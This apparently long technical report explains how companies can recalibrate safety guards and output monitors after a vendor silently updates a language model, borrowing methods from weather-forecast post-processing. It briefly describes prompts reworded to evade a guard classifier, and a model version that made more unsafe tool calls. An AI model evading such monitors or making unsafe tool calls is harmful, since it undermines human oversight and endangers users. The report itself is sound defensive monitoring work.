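Many forecasters take the opposite approach and fit their corrections only on recent weeks, so data from the old model drop out automatically after a change. In *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Mihalina (2026) call such rolling windows one of the most widely used methods of correction. They use a 40-day window and, to avoid fitting noise, a smaller neural network than the one they train on a full year of data.

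*Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) compared a 40-day window with methods that used several years of data to correct temperature forecasts at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. In March 2016, ECMWF had given its model a finer grid, which changed the height of the model's terrain. Any harm from using old data should have appeared in the mountains just after that change.

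The methods trained on several years of data had a median accuracy advantage of about 3% to 5% over the 40-day window. On the plains and in the foothills, they kept this advantage after the upgrade. Even a correction fitted entirely on the old version and then used unchanged for two years kept it. At the alpine stations, the advantage disappeared after the upgrade but returned in a later test whose training years included both versions.

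This is probably because the upgrade changed little. In a reply to reviewers, *Revision of 'npg-2019-49'*, Lang (2019) reports that the model's terrain height changed by 47.4 metres at the most affected station. Air typically cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so this would shift the temperature by only about 0.3 °C. By the formula above, a straight line fitted to new data would then need about 140 days of it to beat the old line, far more than 40. Lang found similar results for rainfall but warns that other model changes could give different results.

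These results are consistent with the Canadian ones. Vallée and Wilson showed that adding new data to old is better than using old data alone, and Lang and colleagues found that keeping the old data is usually better than using only a few weeks of new data. Neither study shows how much weight the new data should get.

*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) shows why no single weight would work everywhere. It tests methods that correct electricity forecasts and gradually discount old data at different rates. The best method during a lockdown discounted old data much faster than the best methods for other periods. Combining methods with different rates, weighted by recent performance, gave lower errors in all four periods than the other adaptive methods in the comparison.

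Lang and colleagues also tried starting each day from the previous day's coefficients and adjusting them by a single step, which resembles lightly fine-tuning an old guard model on new outputs. Compared with the ordinary 40-day window, this helped only a little on the plains and in the foothills, and did worse in the mountains, where some coefficients adapted too slowly. Taking three steps reduced both the losses and the gains. A company that fine-tunes an old guard should therefore test how much training to use. If training stops too early, the guard may keep most of the old version's errors.

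### Marking the version in the data

Engineers can also keep all the old data but mark which version each case came from. They add a variable v, which is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one:

corrected = a + b × forecast + c × v

All the cases help to estimate b, but only the new ones show how far c should be from zero. If the old model was 3 °C too cold and the new one is accurate, c will come out near −3, cancelling the old correction. Estimating this one number takes far fewer new cases than refitting the whole equation. If the slope has also changed, engineers can add a term d × v × forecast, but they then have to estimate two numbers from the new data.

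Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, used such indicators to correct the German weather service's forecasts at 170 stations. The service had replaced its regional model in February 2021. One neural network learned only from the new model's forecasts up to June 2022, and another also learned from forecasts back to March 2017. On the following year's forecasts, the network with the longer record did slightly better. An earlier comparison, across a change in how the service set the model's starting conditions, gave a similar result. Recent wind observations helped more than the extra years, at least in the first few hours of the forecast.

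In preliminary tests, a simpler correction with only a few coefficients did better when fitted only to data from after the latest update, which by then included 585 cases for each station. This fits the formula, because a simple correction soon has enough new data, while a neural network with thousands of weights can still learn from old data. The German service's own MOS system combined both ideas by using version indicators and counting each case from the newest model twice.

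This study provides little evidence about the first weeks after an update, because even the network with the shorter record had about 83,000 cases from the new model. The networks also differed in record length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the indicators.

For a safety corrector, v has to change on the right date. A named snapshot makes this easy, but after a silent update the date has to be inferred from probes. If the vendor rolled out the change over several days, some outputs from those days will have the wrong value of v, so it is safer to leave those days out of the fit.

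### Calculating the new correction without new forecasts

Demaeyer and Vannitsem propose a way to update a correction without any forecasts from the new model. If developers know exactly how they changed the model's equations, they can calculate how the change will shift the average and spread of its forecasts. The calculation uses response theory, which predicts how a small disturbance changes a system's averages.

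The method works because the correction depends only on averages and standard deviations. The slope is the standard deviation of the observations divided by that of the forecasts, and the intercept is set so that the average corrected forecast equals the average observation. If an upgrade makes the forecasts vary less, the slope has to rise.

They first show this in a very simple model driven by random noise. The model's noise has strength Q, which is too large by δQ, and an upgrade removes a share κ of the excess. For forecasts far enough ahead,

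new slope / old slope = 1 / (1 − κδQ/Q)

Suppose the real noise has strength 1.00 and the model's noise has strength 1.25, so the excess δQ is 0.25. If nothing else differs, the old slope is 1.00/1.25, or 0.80. An upgrade that removes half the excess has κ = 0.5, so κδQ/Q is 0.10 and the slope should rise by a factor of 1/0.90, or 1.11, to 0.89. A direct calculation gives the same slope, since the new noise strength is 1.125 and 1.00/1.125 is 0.89.

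They then tested the method on a simplified atmosphere with two layers, treating one version of it as reality. In one experiment, the old forecast model had 20% too much friction between the layers and the new one had 10% too much. In the other, the error in the cooling rate was 10% in the old model and 5% in the new one. The old coefficients failed completely on the new model's forecasts. For up to four days ahead, the calculated coefficients worked almost as well as coefficients fitted on a million new forecasts.

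Beyond four days, a few of the simulated forecasts reacted so strongly to the change that they dominated the averages, and a reliable average would have taken exponentially more runs. This did no practical harm in the experiment, because even a correct fit stopped improving the forecasts after about four days.

The old coefficients did much worse here than in Lang and colleagues' study, probably because these forecasts started from perfect observations. With few other sources of error, even a small change in the model had a large effect.

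Ordinary reforecasts are a strong alternative to this method. Demaeyer and Vannitsem found that 20 runs were enough to calculate good coefficients for up to two days ahead, but that 20 forecasts with the new model would also give good coefficients directly. Their method also needs a linearized version of the forecast model, which traces how small disturbances grow, and the model change written as a mathematical function.

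A vendor's customer has neither, because both require access to the model's weights. Even a vendor would need a new method to calculate how a change in billions of weights alters the share of unsafe answers. The customer's closest substitute is the base-rate formula, which gives new scores without new labels if the vendor reports how the base rate has changed. But the vendor measures that change on its own test prompts, so the customer should treat the figure as provisional until people have labelled outputs from the customer's product.

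### Retuning only the last step

In 1989, before they had UMOS, Canadian forecasters found a remedy that needed less data. Their MOS wind forecasts had lost quality on a new model, so they took perfect prog equations and tuned the results on a small sample of the new model's forecasts. Wilson and Casati report that the tuned forecasts beat the older MOS forecasts by about 1.5 knots in wind speed and 7 to 10 degrees in direction. Some of the gain came from choosing better predictors.

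A company with a general-purpose guard can use it to score a new version's outputs on the first day, then retune only the threshold when labels arrive.

The forecasters meant to retune their equations after every model change, but the ones fitted in 1989 stayed in use until 2000, through several changes. Wilson and Casati believe the equations' quality must have fallen, yet no forecaster complained. A company can't rely on complaints either, since users are unlikely to report dangerous advice they believe.

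### From one fitted number to full retraining

Before choosing a refit, a company needs to know its corrector's current error rates. It should calculate them from new outputs alone, even if it also uses old outputs to fit the corrector. Suppose the corrector missed 10% of unsafe outputs from the old version and misses 25% from the new one. A blend with the weights above, 140 effective old cases and 160 new ones, would give a miss rate of 18%. The 100 new cases alone would give 25%, with a 95% range of about 17% to 35%. This estimate is imprecise, but it isn't biased by the old version's lower miss rate.

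The Canadian limits of 30 and 300 cases don't apply here either. Every day's temperature helps to fit a temperature equation, but at a 1% base rate, 300 random outputs contain only about three unsafe ones, so it makes more sense to count unsafe outputs. Replay also means a company doesn't have to wait for new cases and can get more data by paying for more labels.

The table lists the possible refits from simplest to most complex. The numbers of unsafe outputs are rough guesses for planning, except those in the first row, which come from the calculation below.

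| Refit | Unsafe outputs needed from the new version | What it can repair | Evidence on safety correctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | About 50 | A changed base rate, or scores that all moved equally | Inference |
| Temperature | About 50 | Scores that are too extreme or too cautious | Tested on guards, but not after a vendor update |
| Offset and multiplier | About 100 | Both of the above | Inference |
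| Isotonic regression | Several hundred | Any distortion that keeps the scores in order | Inference |
| Small classifier on old and new data | Several hundred | Some lost ranking | Inference from weather |
| Fine-tuning a guard or rewriter | Thousands | Lost ranking and new kinds of unsafe output | Initial training tested, but not refits after an update |
| Full retraining | Thousands or more, plus old data | The same, if fine-tuning fails | Initial training tested, but not refits after an update |

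**Offset.** Suppose the old base rate was 2%, and reviewers find 50 unsafe outputs in a random sample of 5,000 from the new version. The new base rate is about 1%, so the company should add −0.70 to the log-odds of every score. A count of 50 has a standard error of about 14%, so the 95% range for the offset is about −0.98 to −0.42. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.33, with a range of 0.27 to 0.40. This assumes that the update changed only the base rate. If the scores may have moved too, engineers should fit the offset to the labelled scores instead.

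With very few unsafe outputs, the company can make only part of the change. If s is the standard error of the estimated offset and t is the typical size of the changes after past updates, a standard rule is to apply this share of it:

t² / (t² + s²)

With four unsafe outputs, the estimated change in the offset has a standard error of about 0.5. If past updates typically moved the offset by 0.5, the company should apply half the estimated change. With 50 unsafe outputs, it should apply 93%. Like UMOS, this method relies more on new data as they accumulate, but it also adapts faster if the vendor's updates tend to be large.

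**Temperature scaling** is the only kind of recalibration in the table that researchers have tried on guard models in the studies described so far. Tests by Na and by Liu and colleagues gave mixed results, and none covered a vendor update. Temperature scaling is also poorly suited to the most common kinds of damage, which need an offset.

**Offset and multiplier.** Platt scaling fits both numbers:

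new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If an update lowers every output's log-odds by 1 and changes nothing else, the fit should give a = 1 and b = 1, and engineers can keep the old threshold. Labelling more outputs at high scores doesn't inflate the new scores, because the fit estimates the risk at a given score, not the overall share of unsafe outputs. But if engineers also favoured outputs for another reason, such as a second guard's warning, the new scores will be too high unless the fit uses the sampling weights.

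Choosing a threshold directly takes more data than you might expect. Suppose engineers have 50 unsafe outputs and set the threshold so that the corrector misses five of them. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. With 500 unsafe outputs and 50 misses, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%.

**Isotonic regression.** This method assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. Suppose people label 100 outputs at each of five scores:

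| Old score | Unsafe | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 0.70 |

The outputs scored 0.3 were unsafe slightly more often than those scored 0.5, so the method merges the two groups and gives both the combined rate of 18 in 200. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2020) extends the method to whole probability distributions and recommends the extended version as a general benchmark because it needs almost no choices from the user. In forecasting European rainfall, the extended version was competitive with methods designed for that task.

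This refitting method has two risks for a safety corrector. If people find no unsafe outputs among those with the lowest scores, it will give those outputs a risk of exactly zero, even if the sample was too small to support that. In the example, no output now scores above 0.70, so a company that kept its threshold at 0.9 would block nothing.

**A small classifier on old and new data.** Some companies use a small classifier to combine a guard's score with other information, such as the topic, the length of the answer and a second guard's score. This kind of corrector most resembles a MOS equation, and the Canadian weights and the version indicator, v, should be most useful here. Engineers can give new outputs more weight, add v to the inputs, and use the old outputs to help estimate the effects that haven't changed. They need labels for the new outputs, because Leong's automatic reweighting,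 which used none, often failed.

**Fine-tuning and full retraining.** Old data are more useful here than in weather forecasting. An old forecast paired with an observation becomes misleading once the forecast model changes, but a guard can still learn what dangerous text looks like from old labelled answers, and a rewriter can still learn from old pairs of bad and corrected answers. It is therefore usually better to add new examples to the old training set than to replace it.

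More data doesn't always mean more information. Primo and colleagues trained a single network on all forecast ranges and two daily model runs combined, which gave it 38 times as many cases but only slightly better forecasts. Similarly, training a guard on 50 answers about each of 20 dangerous subjects would probably improve it more than training it on 1,000 slightly different answers about drain cleaner.

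A company should start with the simplest refit that addresses the fault it has measured. If the new version's unsafe outputs still score well above its safe ones, adjusting the scores with an offset and a multiplier will probably be enough. If the two sets of scores overlap much more than before, the company needs to retrain the corrector. With only a few dozen labels, a complex fit will often do worse than a simple one on the prompts set aside for the final test.

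## What to run until the new fit is ready

Refitting a corrector can take days, because people first have to label the new version's outputs. In the meantime, the company can keep the old corrector running or use a stopgap. It could return to an older snapshot, lower the threshold, send uncertain outputs to people, narrow the service, or switch to a corrector that isn't tied to one version.

Suppose a vendor model produces 200,000 outputs a day, of which 1%, or 2,000, are unsafe. The corrector normally misses 5% of the unsafe outputs and stops 1% of the safe ones. The vendor then updates the model without notice, and the miss rate rises to 12%. Misses go from 100 to 240 a day, so if detection, labelling and refitting take seven days, 980 more unsafe outputs than usual reach users. If detection takes two of those days, 280 of the 980 get through before a stopgap can start, so the stopgap can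 prevent at most 700.

| Stopgap | Extra misses a day | Extra safe outputs stopped a day | Unavailable or useless when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 0 | |
| Older snapshot | 0 | 0 | The vendor has retired it, or changed the system behind its name |
| Lower threshold | 0 | 3,960 | The newly missed outputs score no higher than safe ones |
| Review by people | 0, if reviewers make no mistakes | 0, if reviewers make no mistakes | Users need answers at once |
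| Narrower service | Depends on the topic | Everything on that topic | The faults are spread over all topics |
| Different corrector | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | The company has no tested alternative |

### Returning to an older snapshot

Returning to the older snapshot is the best stopgap when it is available, because the company already has a corrector fitted to it. Engineers have to restore that corrector's threshold along with the model. The company loses any improvements the new version made.

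*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, recommends calling a fixed model identifier and recording it with every run. A company that does this can return to the earlier model by changing one line, while one that calls an alias may be unable to specify the older version.

Requesting an old snapshot by name may not return the old model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that when Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, it disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. Engineers who went back to the older name would have received the newer model. If the fault lies in the vendor's filters or serving software, it may also affect every snapshot. Before switching, engineers should replay a few hundred saved prompts on the old snapshot to check that it still behaves as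 it did.

### Lowering the threshold

Suppose lowering the threshold brings the miss rate back to 5% but raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. The corrector catches 140 more unsafe outputs a day and stops 3,960 more safe ones, or about 28 for each miss it prevents. This is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 28 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss may do thousands of times as much harm in a product that discusses medicines, but it may do less than 28 times as much in one that writes marketing copy, where most unsafe outputs are merely rude.

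The company can also lower the threshold partway. The first part of the reduction might catch 90 of the 140 misses but flag 1,500 safe outputs, about 17 for each miss prevented. The rest would catch the other 50 but flag 2,460 more safe outputs, about 49 for each miss prevented. If a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms, the company should make only the first part of the reduction, even though the whole reduction looks just worthwhile on average.

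Engineers can prepare an emergency threshold before any update. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested language models that could decline to decide. It fitted one threshold on ordinary data and another on data altered to imitate a shift, and the stricter of the two exceeded the permitted error rate least often. The paper warns that this finding was made after the fact and needs confirmation, and it recommends reporting how many cases a rule still decides. A company with records of past updates could use the lowest threshold that any earlier version needed.

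Once the company has a few labels, it has to choose how strong a guarantee it wants on the error rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares two options. The first keeps the error rate within its limit on average over possible sets of labelled data. The second keeps it within the limit for all but a chosen share of those sets, say 5%. The second suits products where a single miss would have serious consequences, but its threshold stops more outputs and usually takes more labels to fit.

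### Sending uncertain outputs to people

In the incident, 4,100 outputs a day score between the lowered threshold and the old one. Of these, 140 are the extra misses and 3,960 are safe. The company could have people read these outputs instead of blocking them. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 34 person-hours a day. The reviewers' decisions also serve as labels for the refit.

At $30 an hour, the review costs about $1,025 a day. If a false alarm costs the company 10 cents in annoyed users and support time, lowering the threshold is cheaper, at $396 a day, and is worthwhile if a miss costs more than $2.83. If a false alarm costs 50 cents, lowering the threshold costs $1,980 a day, so review is cheaper, and it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than $7.32. A company can easily redo these sums with its own figures, although the cost of a miss will always be a rough guess.

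Few chat users will wait for a reviewer, and reviewers may not be available at night. Review works better for products that write emails or reports, where a few minutes' delay does little harm. A chat product could block uncertain outputs immediately and use review only to collect labels. Neither review nor a lower threshold helps with unsafe outputs that score near the bottom of the range.

### Narrowing the service

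If the new misses are concentrated in one subject, the company can refuse all questions about it or lower the threshold for that subject alone. Suppose medical questions make up 5% of traffic, or 10,000 outputs a day, and account for 112 of the 140 extra misses. Refusing them all would prevent those misses, but it would take about 89 refusals to prevent each one. Lowering the threshold for medical questions would be better. If that raised the false alarm rate on medical questions from 1% to 3%, it would block only about 200 more safe answers a day.

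Closing a subject makes more sense when the model gets it wrong very often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of outputs that any method must withhold. If a share μ is unsafe and the company will accept a share α among the outputs it delivers, then

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If an update makes 20% of medical answers unsafe and the company accepts 1%, even a perfect corrector has to withhold 19% of those answers. A real corrector would have to withhold more, and users may prefer a clear notice that the product doesn't currently answer medical questions.

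For agents, switching off tools may matter more than blocking topics. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 made unsafe tool calls in 16.8% of tests, against 8.0% for GPT-5.2, but failed less often in the test of written content (9.4% against 17.0%). A company that checked only the text would have thought the new version safer. Until it has checked the tool calls too, it could turn off tools whose effects are hard to undo, such as payments or deleting files. It could also block individual calls and ask the agent for another plan. In 31 such revisions, no agent switched to a different unsafe call, though with so few revisions the true rate could be as high as 9%.

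### Switching to a corrector that works on several models

Like a perfect prog equation in weather forecasting, a corrector that isn't trained for any one vendor model should degrade less after an update than one fitted to a single version.

The idea that a rewriter could transfer between models is older than Aligner. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) recounts an earlier method in which a trained corrector worked about as well on a larger model as a corrector trained anew. Ji and colleagues tested this more widely in 2024, and the eleven models on which they ran Aligner included GPT-4 and Claude 2. These are some of the results for the seven-billion-parameter version on two sets of safety questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA:

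| Upstream model | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | +30.3% | +42.1% | +58.4% | +69.4% |
| GPT-4 | +25.8% | +28.0% | +18.6% | +16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | +9.3% | +7.0% | +9.3% | +8.4% |
| Vicuna-33B | +55.9% | +33.6% | +51.0% | −1.0% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +7.4% | +22.1% | +19.9% | −5.7% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +2.4% | +4.1% | +5.2% | −6.6% |

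Harmlessness rose for all 11 models on both safety sets, which is good evidence that a rewriter can keep working when the model changes. But on HarmfulQA, answers from three models became less helpful. For Llama2-70B-Chat, which was already quite safe, the loss of helpfulness was larger than the gain in harmlessness. GPT-4's answers also became slightly less reliable on a test of common misconceptions. A larger, 13-billion-parameter version of Aligner made no model less helpful on either safety set.

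In the paper, the smaller version's effect on helpfulness averages 68.9% on two sets of ordinary dialogues and 21.9% on the two safety sets, so the second figure is the better guide for a safety corrector.

*Stream Aligner* (2025), by Lou, Ji and colleagues, corrects one sentence at a time and has the upstream model continue from the corrected text. A two-billion-parameter version raised Llama2-70B-Chat's harmlessness by up to 36.0%. The paper gives the largest gain in helpfulness as 41.2% in one place and 76.1% in another. After many corrections, helpfulness fell again because the answers became too wordy. The training data included answers from Llama2-70B-Chat itself, so these results are weak evidence that the corrector would transfer to a new model. The method also needs an interface that lets the upstream model continue from edited text.

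For newer systems, the most relevant test is *AgentBoundary* (2026), which applied one trained corrector to ten combinations of models and agent software. The corrector rewrites the agent's written reasoning before the agent acts, and the agent then chooses its action again. With the corrector, agents completed more legitimate work in all ten combinations. Safety on disguised malicious tasks stayed the same or improved in eight and got worse in two. A comparison method that only blocked tool calls improved safety but reduced useful work on difficult harmless tasks for all four models tested. A customer can use this corrector only if the vendor lets it read and edit the agent's reasoning, and many vendors hide that reasoning.

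Weak rewriters can badly damage answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes an experiment by Suleymanov and colleagues in which 13 models rewrote passages that revealed sensitive information. GPT-5 kept its answers useful and made them slightly longer, while smaller models shortened theirs by 50% to 73%. Both GPT-5 and the smaller models reduced the leaks, so measuring only safety would have missed the difference.

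A company can keep the corrector, add a second guard, and stop any output that either one flags. Leong tried something similar on 49 harmful prompts altered to fool one classifier. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of them. The second guard might help less after a vendor update, because an update isn't an attack on one particular guard. The two guards' false alarms also add up, except where both flag the same safe output.

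### Adjusting the threshold after every label

A company that labels outputs continuously can let software adjust the threshold, using a simple rule from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). They designed the rule for sets of plausible predictions, but it also works for a corrector's miss rate.

Engineers keep a list of the scores of past unsafe outputs and set the threshold so that a share *a* of them would fall below it. They start with *a* at the miss rate they want, here 5%. After each newly labelled unsafe output, the software calculates

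new *a* = old *a* + γ × (0.05 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the corrector let the output through and 0 if it caught it. The step size γ is a small number, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. Four results might go like this:

| Result | Calculation | New *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 5.000% + 0.005 × (5% − 0%) | 5.025% |
| Missed | 5.025% + 0.005 × (5% − 100%) | 4.550% |
| Caught | 4.550% + 0.005 × (5% − 0%) | 4.575% |
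| Missed | 4.575% + 0.005 × (5% − 100%) | 4.100% |

If the list holds 1,000 scores, the threshold has moved from about the 50th lowest to the 41st, so the corrector now stops more outputs. Nineteen catches cancel one miss, so *a* stops drifting only when one unsafe output in 20 gets through.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T results, the average miss rate differs from 5% by at most (0.95 + γ)/(γT), however the data change. With γ = 0.005, this bound is 19 percentage points after 1,000 results and 1.9 after 10,000. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the bound to 2 points after 1,000 results, but a single miss then lowers *a* from 5% to 0.25%, which makes the system stop many more safe outputs. The guarantee holds only if the system blocks everything whenever *a* falls below zero.

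This guarantee covers the long-run average, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual guarantee for data that don't shift. A corrector could still meet it after missing 15% of unsafe outputs for a week and almost none for the next two.

The rule would work in the invented incident, but slowly. Suppose the miss rate is now 2.4 times *a*, so *a* has to fall to about 2.1%. With γ = 0.005, the miss rate would fall on average from 12% to about 7.1% after 100 labelled unsafe outputs and to 5.3% after 250. Refitting a single offset takes only about 50 labelled unsafe outputs, so the rule is a poor way to save labels after one sudden update. It is useful when the vendor keeps changing the model.

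The proof assumes that each result arrives before the next decision. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if each result arrives τ steps late, the rule splits into τ separate sequences that take turns, each learning only from its own results. The limit on the error becomes about τ times as large. With a delay of ten results, the limit after 10,000 results is 19 percentage points instead of 1.9. If a company finds 100 unsafe outputs a day and needs two days to label them, the delay is 200 results and that limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

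El Halabi and Brandt argue that the harm from delayed labels depends on how long the delay is relative to how long old errors remain informative. Labels from two days ago still move the threshold in the right direction if the updated model stays in place for months, but they may not if the vendor changes the model every few days.

**Selective labels** do more damage because they can move the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose the company labels only blocked outputs, perhaps because users appeal against refusals. Every unsafe output it labels is then a catch, and each catch raises *a*. After 200 catches, *a* has doubled to 10%, while the software has recorded no misses. If the company labels only delivered outputs, every unsafe output it labels is a miss, and *a* falls until the corrector blocks everything.

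Uneven sampling causes a milder version of the same problem. If reviewers label 10% of blocked outputs and 1% of delivered ones, they find about 176 catches and 2 misses a day in the incident. The apparent miss rate is 1.3%, so the rule raises the threshold even though the true rate is 12%. Weighting each result by how rarely its group is sampled corrects this on average, but a single miss then counts ten times as much as a catch, so it moves the threshold further.

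Kotte proves that a rule that learns only from the outputs it releases cannot guarantee its error limit under every possible change unless it releases nothing. Kotte also tested a version of the adjustment rule on language models. Under gradual change, it cut the share of set-ups that exceeded their limit from 60% to 4%. When the models moved to a quite different dataset, 14 of 16 set-ups failed with or without the rule. However, the rule as printed makes release easier after an error, when it should make it harder. The code may be right, but the printed formula makes these results hard to rely on.

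The remedy for selective labels is to send a random share of outputs to reviewers, whatever their scores. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns only from such a share. The method was tested on a classifier that sorted prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was 79% accurate on plain prompts and 59% accurate on prompts reworded to evade it. With labels for about 5% of prompts, the method did nearly as well as Gibbs and Candès's rule did with labels for all of them.

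The guarantee was much weaker than the results. For the 6,404 reworded prompts, it allowed the share of correct sets to fall 25 points below the chosen level. In one test, the method listed an average of three possible classes per prompt and included the right one 72% of the time, which often wouldn't settle whether to block something. The random 5% sample is still worth copying. In the incident, it would mean reading 10,000 outputs a day, which would take about 83 hours, so most companies would choose a smaller share.

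Software doesn't have to adjust the threshold constantly. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of language models' tool calls, found that recalibration roughly halved violations of the risk limit when the data had shifted a lot. It recommends waiting until the measured shift is nearly large enough to push the old threshold over the risk limit, because recalibrating after small shifts blocks useful work for little gain.

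### What to record

Several things change within days during an incident, and their order is hard to remember a month later, so a written record helps. A position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, proposes a standard record, called a drift-audit artifact, for research that relies on vendors' models. It contains a small set of probes that check fixed requirements, such as whether the model still refuses a certain request, along with machine-readable details of the versions used and a script that repeats the checks. The paper predicts that this would make results easier to reproduce and changes quicker to diagnose, but this still has to be tested.

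A company can use the same three parts and add its labels and decisions. For the incident, the record might include:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Probe results | Last normal result March 3, 06:00; first changed result March 3, 07:00 |
| Vendor model | Name requested, name returned, settings and system prompt |
| Corrector | Version, threshold 0.90, date and data of the last fit |
| Labels | Outputs, scores, labels, sampling weights and policy version |
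| Labelling model | Version and full prompt |
| Decisions | March 5: threshold lowered to 0.77, by whom, why, and until when |

The two probe times matter because the vendor may never supply a date for the change. *Auditing a Moving Target* found that vendors date retirements and redirects, but no document it examined gave a date for a model change made under the same name. The labelling model's prompt belongs in the record because *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that rewording a judge's prompt can change an evaluation's conclusions. That paper's pipeline keeps the original outputs and derives every later table from them, so engineers can trace any figure back to those outputs.

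### When to end the stopgap

On the day it starts a stopgap, the company should write down the test that the new fit must pass to replace it. Otherwise people will be tempted to accept whatever the new fit achieves. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest setting a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, so that good results on common tasks can't hide a failure on a dangerous one. In their example, a coding assistant must pass over 95% of database tests and have no security violations. They admit that they chose such marks by intuition, and their trial had only 25 prompts.

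A mark of zero also needs a stated sample size. For the incident, a workable test might be:

1. On replayed prompts that engineers set aside before the refit, the new fit misses no more than 25 of 500 unsafe outputs. This puts the miss rate below about 7% with 95% confidence.
2. Its false alarm rate is back to about 1%.
3. It passes separately on each of the most dangerous subjects.
4. The probes show no change since the company collected the outputs for the refit.

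If the new fit passes, engineers can move a tenth of the traffic to it for a day or two before moving the rest. They should keep the stopgap's settings in case the vendor reverses the update. The test needs a deadline, after which someone senior must decide whether to extend the stopgap or close part of the service. Without a deadline, a stopgap can last for years, as Canada's 1989 wind equations did.
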